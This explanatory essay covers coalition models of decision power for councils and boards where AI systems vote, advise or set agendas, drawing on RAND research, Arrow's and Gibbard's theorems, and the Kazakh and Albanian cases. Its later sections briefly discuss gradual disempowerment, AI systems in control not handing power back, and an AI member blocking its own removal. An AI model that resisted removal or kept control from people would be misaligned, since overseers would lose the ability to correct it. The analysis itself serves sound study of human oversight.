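# Coalition models of decision power shared between people and AI systems

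## Groups, coalitions and the roles AI systems can hold

Coalition models of decision power list which sets of a group's members can settle a question by acting together. They belong to the theory of voting games and to social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group reaches one decision from its members' preferences. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) notes that researchers have used measures built on these models to evaluate political bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. A member is anything that holds a vote, so the same models fit a board or council on which AI systems vote alongside people.

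Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, and Alvin Moon, a mathematician, both at the American policy research organisation RAND, added AI systems to a model of group choice and tracked how many people and how many AI systems its decisive coalitions contained. Boudreaux describes the work in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). They worry that people could gradually lose control of collective decisions as people leave decision roles, AI systems take seats, or AI systems come to control the options that people see.

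### Who can settle a question

A deciding group is a set of members who settle questions together. Its decision rule determines which combinations of votes pass a proposal. In most groups the rule is a quota, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass.

A committee has five members, A, B, C, D and E, with one vote each and a quota of three votes to pass a proposal. A coalition is any set of these members, whether or not they have an agreement. There are 32 coalitions, counting the empty set and the whole committee. A coalition is decisive (many authors say "winning") if its members can pass a proposal by all voting for it, however the others vote. Sixteen coalitions are decisive: the ten groups of three, the five groups of four, and the full committee. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, since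 larger coalitions can lose any one member and still pass the proposal.

Members need not have equal votes. In the general form that Kakimura and Terai use, each member p has a weight w_p, the quota is q, and a coalition S wins when its weights add up to at least q:

w(S) = Σ w_p ≥ q, summing over the members p of S.

Suppose A, B and C now hold three votes each and D and E hold one each, for a total of eleven. Only the quota changes between rows of the table below.

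| Quota | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members with a veto | Powerless members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | AB, AC, BC | none | D, E |
| 7 | ABC, and any two of A, B, C together with D or E | none | none |
| 9 | ABC | A, B, C | D, E |
| 11 | ABCDE | all five | none |

At a quota of six, any two large members can pass a proposal on their own, while one large member and both small ones have only five votes. No result ever depends on the small members, D and E, so they are powerless, meaning that they belong to no minimal decisive coalition. At a quota of seven, two large members are one vote short, and D or E can supply the deciding vote. D has about nine per cent of the votes in both cases. A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to that member's power, which is the main reason for working with coalitions.

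Passing a proposal and stopping one are different abilities. A blocking coalition is a set of members whose refusal leaves the others below the quota. A, D and E together hold five votes, too few to pass a proposal at a quota of seven, but if they refuse, B and C have only six votes and the proposal fails. A member who can block alone has a veto, as A, B and C each do at a quota of nine. A veto holder may still never get a proposal through. The distinction between passing and blocking disappears when an odd number of members have equal votes and decide by simple majority. For example, any three of five members can do both.

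The quota should exceed half the total votes, because otherwise two coalitions with no member in common could pass contradictory proposals. Some ordinary rules also cannot be expressed in weights. Suppose the five need at least two votes from among A, B and C, and at least one from D and E. If A, B and C each have weight x, and D and E each have weight y, then two of the first three plus one of the last two must reach the quota, while A, B and C alone must not. So 2x + y is greater than 3x, which means y is greater than x. But A, D and E must not reach the quota either, so 2x + y is greater than x + 2y, which means x is greater than y, a contradiction. (Unequal weights within each set don't help, because averaging them leads to the same contradiction.) For a rule like this, one has to list the decisive coalitions directly. This has some practical importance for mixed groups, because an obvious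 safeguard, requiring a majority of the people as well as a majority of all members, can produce a rule that weights cannot express.

### Four roles for an AI system

If the earlier committee, with one vote per member and a quota of three, brings in an AI system, the effect on power depends on the system's role.

The system may become the committee's sixth voting member. A majority is then four, and the whole list of coalitions has to be redrawn. From here on, "AI member" means a system that holds a vote in this way.

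An AI system may instead be a delegate that casts a person's vote. If B lets a system vote for her, the committee still has five votes and the same ten minimal decisive coalitions, and she can take her vote back. But if B, C and D all delegate to the same system, it casts three of the five votes, enough to pass anything, and the list of coalitions doesn't show this.

An adviser has no vote and belongs to no coalition. It can influence a decision only through the people who vote, and they may or may not follow its recommendations. Boudreaux would like to measure how often people override such recommendations, among other trends.

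An agenda setter chooses the proposals that the group votes on. A system that cuts forty bids for a contract down to three has no vote, but it eliminates thirty-seven bidders before the committee chooses freely among the rest. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle way for people to lose influence, because they would not know about the options that never reached them.

An AI system can hold several of these roles at once, and its official title may not describe any of them accurately. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much a system's title can differ from its actual role.

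### A board member in Kazakhstan and a "minister" in Albania

Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds and invests Kazakhstan's national assets, announced in October 2025 that a neural network named SKAI had become a "digital independent member" of its board of directors, with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). According to Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, its vote extends to strategic, financial and governance decisions. SKAI also acts as an adviser by analysing regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. A government notice, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, records SKAI's first board meeting, which the prime minister chaired. In August 2026, the fund's membership page, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, still listed SKAI, after seven people.

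The definitions above allow a rough estimate of how much power the eighth seat could carry. If each member has one vote and a proposal needs a majority of all members (the fund's actual rule may differ), adding SKAI to the seven people raised the number of votes needed from four to five. Four people who agree now need either a fifth person or SKAI, so when the people support a proposal by four to three, SKAI's vote decides whether it passes. SKAI would have less power if the chairman had a casting vote in a tie, because the four would then win without SKAI whenever he was one of them.

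All of that depends on whether SKAI's vote counts. The fund and the government say it does, but they are describing their own project. Fergana News, which covers Central Asia, reported that SKAI would decide on equal terms with the other members and asked whether the project was a publicity stunt. The board as a body holds legal authority over the fund's decisions. The announcement does not settle whether Kazakh law would uphold a resolution that passed only because of SKAI's vote.

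Albania's Diella has a weaker formal position than its title of minister suggests. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister for artificial intelligence and promised fully incorruptible public tenders. However, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers and made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The Council of Ministers' website still introduced Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, in a profile that Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduced when the Constitutional Court heard a challenge to the arrangement.

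Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament had brought that challenge. The court rejected it on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to an Albanian news report, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges found that Diella is a software platform without legal personality, that nobody had appointed it to the Council of Ministers, and that it is a tool for processing data, particularly in public procurement. In the court's view, a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official or body that the law gives the power to remains responsible for anything done through the system.

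The opposition lost and the decrees stay in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). But the majority did not rule on the merits, so the decision does not endorse the idea of an AI minister. The majority held that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that the court could review, and that the members of parliament lacked standing to raise a dispute over powers. It added, in a passage that *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes, that the rules on who may hold office do not apply to Diella because it is not a person. Two judges dissented. They started from much the same premise but concluded that presenting Diella as a minister conflicts with the law, because a minister must be a natural person who bears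 political and legal responsibility. No judge treated Diella as a lawful holder of ministerial power. In the terms used here, it is at most an adviser, though it could become an agenda setter if officials let it screen out bids before anyone else looked at them.

### Formal power, effective power and getting one's way

The Albanian court settled a question about formal power, the influence that a decision rule or a law gives. Effective power is influence over what happens, and it also depends on skills, resources and who needs whom. If E is the only person on the committee who can read the accounts, E may decide most financial questions with one vote out of five. Diella has no formal power, and in October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a true decision-making role. It could gain effective power without a new decree if officials routinely signed whatever its analysis of a tender recommended.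 Albanians would still know from the court's principle whom to hold responsible, but they could learn very little from it about who or what had picked the winner.

Power also differs from getting what one wants. If D always agrees with the majority of A, B and C in the earlier weighted committee with a quota of six, D is on the winning side of every vote, but removing D's votes would change no result. B might lose half the time and still be pivotal whenever she wins with only one other large member, because a different vote from her would have changed the result.

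In a five-person committee with equal votes, a member who always sides with the majority is pivotal in every three-to-two vote, because switching sides would change the result. The same member changes nothing when the count is five to nothing or four to one. A record of wins is therefore not enough to tell how often the member was pivotal, because it leaves out the margins.

The same problem arises when judging an AI adviser by its record. If a board follows 98 of its 100 recommendations, the adviser may be steering the board, or it may have learned to recommend what the board would have chosen anyway, in which case it resembles D. To tell which, one would need to know what the board would have decided without the advice, and the simplest way to find out is to have its members write down their choice before they see the recommendation. Boudreaux says he similarly sets out his ideas in his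 own work before he asks a model anything, because he expects to accept whatever it gives him.

### The council example

The following sections use one example. A council of five people decides by majority, so three votes pass a proposal. The five then admit four AI members. Each of the nine members has one vote, and five votes now pass a proposal.

People still hold most of the seats, but they can now pass something without AI votes only if all five agree. Before the change, any three people who agreed could settle a question over the objections of the other two. Now those three need two more votes, from people or AI members. The number of minimal decisive coalitions rises from 10 to 126, and only one of the 126 consists entirely of people. Four AI members who agree need the support of just one person.

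These figures depend on simplifying assumptions. The nine members make up their minds separately. Proposals come from outside the council, and no member chooses them. Members don't trade votes or bargain over rewards. Membership stays fixed once the four have joined. Whoever wins the vote can carry out the decision, and the people can still judge questions for themselves and reverse decisions. The later sections change one assumption at a time and show how each change affects who holds power in the council.

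## Measuring human influence by decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose using coalition counts like those for the council to track human agency, people's capacity to shape what their groups decide. They start from a worry, found in several theories, that once people make too few of the decisions, they may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing to take decision-making back. No widely accepted metric shows how far such a process has gone, and they wanted one that could reveal a point of no return before a group reaches it.

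### What the model takes from social choice theory

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to how people could jointly control the way developers build and deploy AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux apply the theory to groups that AI systems have joined. They change a group in small steps and track what happens to its decisive coalitions.

Much of the theory still uses a framework built by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a fixed list of people who each rank a fixed set of options, and a procedure that turns their rankings into a group ranking. A coalition is decisive between options x and y if the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does. Two of Arrow's conditions can be stated in terms of coalitions. One requires the group to follow any strict preference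 that all its members share, so the whole group is always decisive. The other rules out a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group must always follow, so no coalition of one may be decisive between every pair of options.

Because the definition refers to a pair of options, a coalition can be decisive on some questions and not on others. The council uses one rule for every question, so one list of decisive coalitions is enough. If its AI members could vote only on the budget, it would need one list for the budget and another for all other questions, and a single figure for "human influence in the council" would not show the difference.

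The list of decisive coalitions doesn't always determine what the group chooses. Suppose any two of three people form a decisive coalition, and the three rank the options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whatever the group picks, some decisive coalition prefers another option. Counting coalitions can therefore measure who is able to settle a question without predicting the answer.

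Arrow's framework holds the people and the options fixed, and each of Moon and Boudreaux's three pathways changes one of them. Human disenfranchisement removes people from the list of members, AI enfranchisement adds AI systems to that list, and AI agenda control changes which options reach the people who vote. Comparing the coalitions before and after the change shows a pathway's effect.

### The metrics applied to the council

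Moon and Boudreaux name three metrics that they consider applicable to a wide variety of decision processes: the distribution of decisive coalitions, and the size and composition of the minimal ones. The calculations below are a reconstruction from those descriptions, and the formulas in the RAND model may differ. Here, distribution means how many decisive coalitions contain one person, two people and so on. Size means the number of members in a minimal coalition, and composition means how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

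The five people alone have 16 decisive coalitions, 10 of them minimal. After the four AI members join, there are 256 decisive coalitions. Of these, 5 contain one person, 50 contain two, 110 three, 75 four and 16 all five. The minimal coalitions all have five members and divide as follows.

| People | AI members | Minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 |
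| 1 | 4 | 5 |

The 60, for example, is the ten ways to choose three of the five people multiplied by the six ways to choose two of the four AI members. People are the majority in 81 of the coalitions and AI members in the other 45.

The average minimal coalition in the table has about 2.8 people among its five members, or five-ninths, which is exactly the people's share of the seats. When all votes are equal, every member belongs to the same number of minimal coalitions (70 of the 126 here), so the average composition always equals the share of seats. The spread around the average is therefore more informative than the average itself, which only repeats the share of seats.

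The metrics respond differently to different changes in the council.

| Council | Size of minimal coalitions | Number | All human | AI majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after two leave | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI members | 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Five people and four AI members | 5 | 126 | 1 | 45 |

If two people leave and nobody takes their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide. The minimal coalitions are still entirely human, but they are fewer and smaller, because two people have lost their say and a decision now needs the agreement of only two people instead of three. If two AI members take the empty seats, there are again ten minimal coalitions of three, as in the original council, but their composition changes. An organisation that tracked only the size of minimal coalitions would miss the arrival of the AI members,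 and one that tracked only the AI members' share of them would miss the departure of the two people if their seats stayed empty. The distribution of the number of people in each decisive coalition shows both changes. In the original council, no decisive coalition has fewer than three people. After the two leave, three of the four decisive coalitions have two people, and if AI members take the empty seats, three of the 16 have only one.

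The metrics can also give opposite results. Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The number of minimal coalitions moves towards that state when two people leave the council (from ten to three) and away from it when four AI members join (from ten to 126). Yet only the change that adds AI members looks like a loss of human control when judged by composition, so a rising count alone does not show that human control is safe.

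Agenda control is harder to count. Suppose an AI system without a vote chooses which proposals the original five people see. The ten minimal coalitions of three people remain, so every metric keeps its old value. An analyst can fix this by treating the system as a member whose consent every proposal needs. Each of the ten minimal coalitions then consists of three people and the system. The number of all-human coalitions falls from ten to zero only because the analyst noticed the filter and modeled it.

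Firms already use systems that come close to this. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift* describes AI systems that create, refine, rank and present options to managers, including one at a large retailer that looks for employees with unrecognised potential. If the managers can still promote someone the system did not pick, treating it as a member with a veto overstates its power, and the system may even have widened their choice. The correct count depends on whether people can add an option themselves, which a list of voting rights doesn't show.

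### A larger group or less human influence?

Adding four AI members reduces the number of all-human coalitions from ten to one, but it dilutes each original member's influence by the same amount as adding four people would. Either way, the enlarged council has 126 minimal coalitions of five, only one of which consists of the original five members. Any three of them who agree need two more votes.

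Most of the drop comes early, too. The next table follows the council as it admits members one at a time under majority rule.

| New members | Votes to pass | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of the original five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 (14%) |
| 3 | 5 | 56 | 1 (1.8%) |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 (0.8%) |
| 5 | 6 | 210 | 0 |

Adding one newcomer cuts the share by two-thirds, even though the original members still hold five of the six seats. Moon and Boudreaux expect their metrics to help detect nonlinear acceleration in the loss of agency. In a small group, though, a sharp fall may result only from the rapid growth in the number of combinations and the rise in the quota at every second admission. A fair comparison would use an all-human council of the same size as the mixed one, to cancel out the effect of size.

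The remaining difference is whether the new member is a person or an AI system, and this is difficult to interpret. A council of five accountants and four lawyers has the same table of compositions (1, 20, 60, 40 and 5). Few would conclude that the accountants had lost control of the council, because the count is only as meaningful as the division into two kinds of member.

There are good reasons to think that the division between people and AI systems matters more than the one between accountants and lawyers. Moon and Boudreaux are concerned with the agency of people collectively, and adding four more people leaves that intact even though the original five lose influence. A new human member also has a stake in the outcome as a person and can be held accountable for a vote. But these reasons don't show how much influence the people in the mixed council have actually lost, and neither do the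 coalition counts, which are the same however the AI members vote. If all four AI members always voted with the majority of the five people, every vote would end as it did before they joined. If all four opposed every proposal, the people would need unanimity to pass anything.

When fewer all-human coalitions are decisive, people depend more on the votes of AI members. Whether people have lost influence depends on what determines those votes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* treats AI development as a series of collective decisions and argues that meaningful control requires attention to all of them. A council that chose its AI members, set their instructions and could replace them would have influence over their votes that coalition counts do not measure. A council that accepted its AI members from an outside supplier would lack that influence, and the supplier might then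 have more influence than any person with a seat.

Another way to avoid confusing size with influence is to start from individuals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) assigns each person a level of power and combines these levels into an aggregate that strongly penalizes inequality. Under one of its axioms, adding a person of unlimited power leaves the aggregate unchanged, so a very powerful newcomer cannot make up for the powerlessness of others.

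A measure like this covers people whether or not they hold seats, so it would still count the two people who left the council, while a list of coalitions omits them. That seems a real advantage if the worry is about human beings in general and not only about council members. The practical disadvantage is that somebody has to estimate each person's power, whereas anyone who knows the members and the voting rule can count coalitions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also mentions an intermediate option, which would measure the power of groups of people by the collective goals they can attain.

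### Requiring a minimum number of human votes

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each domain needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They also suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the composition of coalitions as a measurable dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

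In the council, such a rule could require five votes in total, with at least three from people. The 45 minimal coalitions with an AI majority can then no longer pass proposals. The other 81 remain, each with three, four or five people among its five members. No larger coalition becomes minimal, because a coalition with at least three people and more than five members can always drop a member and still pass a proposal. The next table shows what happens at other levels.

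| Human votes required | Minimal coalitions | People who can block without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 5 |
| 2 | 121 | 4 |
| 3 | 81 | 3 |
| 4 | 21 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Requiring one human vote changes nothing, since the AI members already need one person's vote. If five are required, every person has a veto and the AI members are powerless, because the only minimal coalition is the five people. Between one and five, each additional required vote makes it easier for people to stop a proposal, but harder to pass one when people disagree or are absent. For example, if three human votes are required and two people are absent, the council cannot act unless the other three all agree.

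A human participation threshold protects people against decisions that too few of them support, but they still depend just as much on AI votes to pass decisions that most of them want. If three people support a proposal, and the other two people and all four AI members oppose it, the proposal fails with or without the threshold. It would have passed in the original council. Among the 81 minimal coalitions, there is still only one made up entirely of people.

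Samruk-Kazyna's board illustrates the gap. If five of its eight votes pass a proposal, as assumed earlier, any five members include at least four of the seven people. A rule requiring support from a majority of the people would therefore never change a result, and SKAI would still decide the outcome whenever the people split four to three in favour.

An alternative is to give people heavier votes, which addresses their power to pass proposals. If each person in the council had two votes and each AI member one, the total would be 14 and a majority would be eight. Any four people could then pass a proposal without AI support. There would be 75 minimal coalitions: five with four people, 60 with three people and two AI members, and ten with two people and all four AI members. The drawback is that two people could now prevail over the other three with the support of all four AI members.

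No set of weights reproduces the threshold of three exactly. Suppose each person has x votes and each AI member has y. Three people and two AI members must be able to pass a proposal, while four people alone must not, so 3x + 2y is greater than 4x, and 2y is greater than x. Two people and four AI members must also fail, so 3x + 2y is greater than 2x + 4y, and x is greater than 2y, which contradicts the first result. A council that wants this safeguard has to make it a separate condition and count human votes on their own.

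The wording of the human-vote requirement matters if membership changes. Suppose two people leave, so that three people and four AI members remain and four votes pass a proposal. A fixed requirement of three human votes would give each person a veto. "A majority of the people" would mean two votes, and 18 of the 22 minimal coalitions would be half people and half AI members. If only one person remained, that person's vote alone would meet the majority requirement. A threshold defined as a share of the people offers little protection against human disenfranchisement, so it would also need a minimum number of human seats.

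In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), which calls the agreement modest in scope. In coalition terms, every decisive coalition on that question should be all human. This strict requirement is simpler to state than a threshold for a mixed group because no AI system has a vote to count. However, it covers only the decision itself, so a leader who decides within minutes based on an AI system's warning would satisfy it.

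### Votes that people hold but don't use

A human vote may reflect little human judgment. Suppose a proposal needs three human votes and passes with the support of three people and two AI members, but one of the three people approves whatever the AI members support. The vote meets the requirement even though only two people have judged the proposal, which the requirement was supposed to prevent. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes researchers' fear that people will become thoughtless "approvers" in this way.

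*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions which regard human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will keep reducing its role, until people retain voting rights and formal authority but actual power lies elsewhere. Every coalition metric could stay at its original value throughout this decline. The argument is theoretical and concerns a future around 2049, and it doesn't establish that any institution has reached that condition.

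Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) offers some evidence on individual judgment. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude to find how often they undermined users' judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. The unit of analysis is one user in one conversation. To apply such findings to the council, one would need to know whether the same thing happens to people who vote, and to enough of them at once to change a result.

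Boudreaux's list of trends to watch covers part of this gap. He would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have for a decision, and whether an AI system's authority extends to one task or many. In the RAND interview, he says the researchers are developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track how the composition of their coalitions changes over time, because each step towards delegation may look reasonable on its own. For the council, that would mean recording both who was able to pass each proposal under the rules and whether the people who voted had the time and information to reject it.

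## The end state in which one coalition decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux propose their end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices", as a target for monitoring. In that state, a group can settle a question only if it includes everyone in that coalition, so each member of the coalition has a veto and nobody outside it has any power.

The total number of decisive coalitions can stay the same even when one coalition comes to decide everything. If one member of the nine-member council decided everything, the 256 sets containing that member would be decisive, as many as under majority rule. But the number of minimal decisive coalitions would fall from 126 to one.

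Two results in social choice theory, one by Arrow and one by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, explain why a single coalition is a natural limit. Both start from consistency requirements and end with M, though the RAND model may reach it differently.

### Arrow's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Arrow's result startling, because no procedure for ranking options as a group meets a short list of conditions that look modest one by one. With at least three options and a finite group, the conditions are:

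- The procedure works for any rankings that the members might have.
- If every member prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how the members rank those two, and not on what they think of z (independence).
- The result is a true ranking, possibly with ties. If x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z (consistency).
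- No single person is decisive on every pair of options.

Any procedure that meets the first four conditions violates the last. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves this using decisive coalitions, a notion that *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) traces to Arrow.

The proof begins with a coalition that is decisive on one pair, A over B. Suppose its members rank A first, B second and C third, while everyone else prefers B to C and puts A wherever they like. The group ranks A above B because the coalition does, and B above C because everybody does, so by consistency it ranks A above C. The outsiders could have held any view on A against C, so by independence the coalition can always get A above C. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs. The coalition is therefore decisive on every pair, which is why the end state includes the words "for all choices".

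Reserving some decisions for people is a familiar safeguard, but it conflicts with Arrow's conditions. Suppose the council leaves the choice between A and B to its people and the choice between C and D to its AI members. Under Arrow's conditions, each group would then be decisive on every choice, and whenever they disagreed about A and B, the council would have to rank A both above and below B. Real organisations often divide authority, but they decide budgets and appointments separately instead of ranking every combination of the two in a single list.

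### How the coalitions shrink to one person

Number the five people in the original council 1 to 5. Suppose that {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} are both decisive, that the council's procedure meets the first four conditions, and that people have these preferences:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | C, A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 and 5 | B, C, A |

People 1, 2 and 3 prefer A to B, so the council ranks A above B. People 3, 4 and 5 prefer B to C, so it ranks B above C. To be consistent, the council must then rank A above C, although four of the five people prefer C to A. The argument would still work if any of those four swapped A and C. Person 3 can therefore make the council rank A above C whatever the others think, and by the earlier argument person 3 is decisive on every other pair.

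*Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) proves the general version in the same way, by showing that the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive. The overlap is never empty, since a coalition with no members cannot decide anything. In a finite group, repeatedly taking overlaps therefore leads to a single decisive coalition that lies inside all the others. The group has then reached the end state, and this coalition is M, which may still contain several people.

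Narrowing the coalition to one person depends on how the procedure handles ties. Suppose some members prefer A to B, the rest prefer B to A, and the group declares a tie. Insert C just below A in everyone's ranking. Everyone prefers A to C, and B is tied with A, so the group must rank B above C. Now insert C just above A instead, and the same reasoning puts C above B. But each member ranks B and C in the same order in both cases, so by independence the group's ranking of B and C must also be the same. So the group cannot tie, and one side must prevail. A further step like the one from A and B to A and C makes that side decisive on every pair.

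If M had two or more members, it could be split into two smaller parts. Either the first part would be decisive, or everybody outside it would be. In the second case, the other part of M would also be decisive, because it is the overlap between M and that outside group. Either way, a coalition smaller than M would be decisive, which contradicts the definition of M, so M is one person.

Bossert and Suzumura note that in an infinite population, the overlaps between decisive coalitions need not end in a single individual, and procedures without a dictator exist. This exception does not apply to a council, which remains finite however many AI systems it admits.

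### How majority rule escapes

Mathematicians call a family of coalitions with these properties an ultrafilter. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* explain it as a rule for which sets count as "large": the whole group is large, a set is large exactly when the rest of the group is not, and the overlap of two large sets is large. Majorities in a council of five meet the first two conditions but not the third, since {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} are both majorities but their overlap, {3}, is not.

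The drawback is that the majority's preferences can form a cycle. With the rankings in the table, a majority prefers A to B by three votes to two, B to C by three to two, and C to A by four to one. The council keeps its ten minimal coalitions but sometimes has no consistent ranking to act on.

The same thing can happen after the four AI members join. The five people form a decisive coalition, and so do person 3 and the four AI members. Only person 3 belongs to both. In this example, person 3 keeps the ranking A, B, C, the other four people rank C, A, B, and the AI members rank B, C, A. Then A beats B by five votes to four, B beats C by five to four, and C beats A by eight to one.

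Not every disagreement leads to a cycle. If the options are budget sizes, and each member has a preferred amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction, majority rule ranks the options consistently. This only requires giving up the demand that the procedure work for any rankings. A council that argues mainly about amounts can therefore use majority rule and stay consistent without having to let one coalition decide everything.

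### Gibbard's oligarchies

Gibbard found a less extreme version of the end state in a paper for a Harvard graduate seminar in 1968–69. Arrow, John Rawls and Amartya Sen ran the seminar (Weymark 2014, *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*). Gibbard kept the rule that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, but he dropped the matching rule for ties. The argument against ties then fails, and M can have more than one member.

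The result is a liberum veto oligarchy, which Gibbard calls "vastly unsatisfactory" in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014). The name refers to the old Polish parliament, where one member could stop a bill. The group prefers one option to another when all the oligarchs do, and declares a tie when they disagree. Suppose the oligarchs are person 1, who ranks the options B, A, C, and person 2, who ranks them A, C, B. They both prefer A to C, but disagree about A against B and about B against C. The group therefore ranks A above C, even though it treats both as tied with B. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), Gibbard presents the theorem as a reply to Frederic Schick, who had hoped to escape Arrow's problem by allowing ties of this sort.

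Moon and Boudreaux's definition of the end state allows M to have more than one member, so Gibbard's theorem matches it more closely than Arrow's does. Bossert and Suzumura also prove a converse, which is that whichever members one puts in M, some rule meets the remaining conditions and makes M the only minimal coalition, provided that the group may leave some pairs of options unranked. The nine-member council therefore has 511 possible end states, one for each non-empty set of members, and the conditions don't favour any of them over the others. M consists only of people in 31 of them, only of AI members in 15, and of both in 465.

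A council that only wants to rule out cycles can share power more widely. Suppose one option ranks above another only if at least seven of the nine members vote for it, and the two are otherwise tied. A cycle through four options would need four such votes, each with at most two members against, so there could be at most eight dissents in total. But each of the nine members would have to dissent at least once, because no member's own ranking contains a cycle. Cycles are therefore impossible with four or fewer options, though they become possible with five. The council has 36 minimal coalitions, and no member has a veto.

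Blair and Pollak (1982) found that once there are more options than members, any rule that avoids cycles and meets Arrow's other requirements gives some individual a veto over at least a certain number of pairs of options. The share of pairs that someone can veto approaches 100 per cent as the number of options grows. An AI system that drafts hundreds of proposals could easily give a small council more options than it has members, although the council could still choose to accept cycles.

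### Who belongs to the last coalition

Unanimity is the most inclusive voting rule, and it meets the definition of the end state. If all nine council members must agree, the whole council is the only minimal coalition, and it is decisive on every question. The table below compares several rules for the same nine members.

| Who can pass a proposal | Minimal coalitions | People in each |
|---|---|---|
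| Any five members | 126 | 1 to 5 |
| All nine members together | 1 | 5 |
| The five people together | 1 | 5 |
| One particular person | 1 | 1 |
| The four AI members together | 1 | 0 |
| Any three AI members | 4 | 0 |

A stricter human participation threshold moves the council closer to the end state, if closeness is measured only by the number of minimal coalitions. But the strictest threshold, which requires all five people to agree, gives the AI members no power.

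The definition also does not cover some cases in which people have lost all their power. If any three of the four AI members can pass a proposal and human votes have no effect, there are still four minimal coalitions, so the council has not reached the formal end state. A single minimal coalition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of human influence.

Adding composition, one of Moon and Boudreaux's own metrics, fixes most of this. An end state excludes people from formal power if M contains only AI members. The size of M still matters when all its members are human, because in a council where one person decides everything, M is entirely human but the other four people have no power.

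Mixed cases are harder to judge. Under unanimity, each of the five people can block any new proposal, but if expelling an AI member also takes all nine votes, that member can block its own removal. A veto lets people stop future decisions, but it can also preserve existing arrangements that they would now like to undo. Whether unanimity favours people therefore depends on what is already in place when they adopt it.

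### No force towards the end state and no lock on it

Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems sort voting rules by whether they are consistent. They assume a fixed group and a fixed rule and don't model change over time, so they cannot predict that a society will move from many minimal coalitions to one. A council can use majority rule for centuries and have occasional cycles without moving any closer to M.

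Any shift in decision power needs a cause from outside the theorems. One cause, proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that AI replaces human labour and thinking, which can weaken the means by which people control large institutions, including voting and consumer choice. The argument is about economies and states, and it could be right even if no group ever adopted a consistent ranking procedure. The process also need not end with one coalition, since several AI systems could keep outvoting one another after people had lost their say.

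The theorems also don't explain why a group would be unable to leave the end state. If the choice of voting rule is among the questions M can settle, its members can restore majority rule whenever they all agree to. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives practical reasons why this might not happen: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing the systems could be very costly. A count of minimal coalitions measures none of these things, so even if the count is one, an organisation can't infer from it whether it could still reverse course.

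## How often a member's vote changes the result

A list of decisive coalitions shows whether a member matters at all, but it doesn't rank the members who do. A power index measures how often each member is pivotal, meaning able to change the result by voting differently. This frequency depends on which patterns of votes one expects, and the two most common indices, Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik, are based on different expectations.

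### Counting coalitions and counting orders

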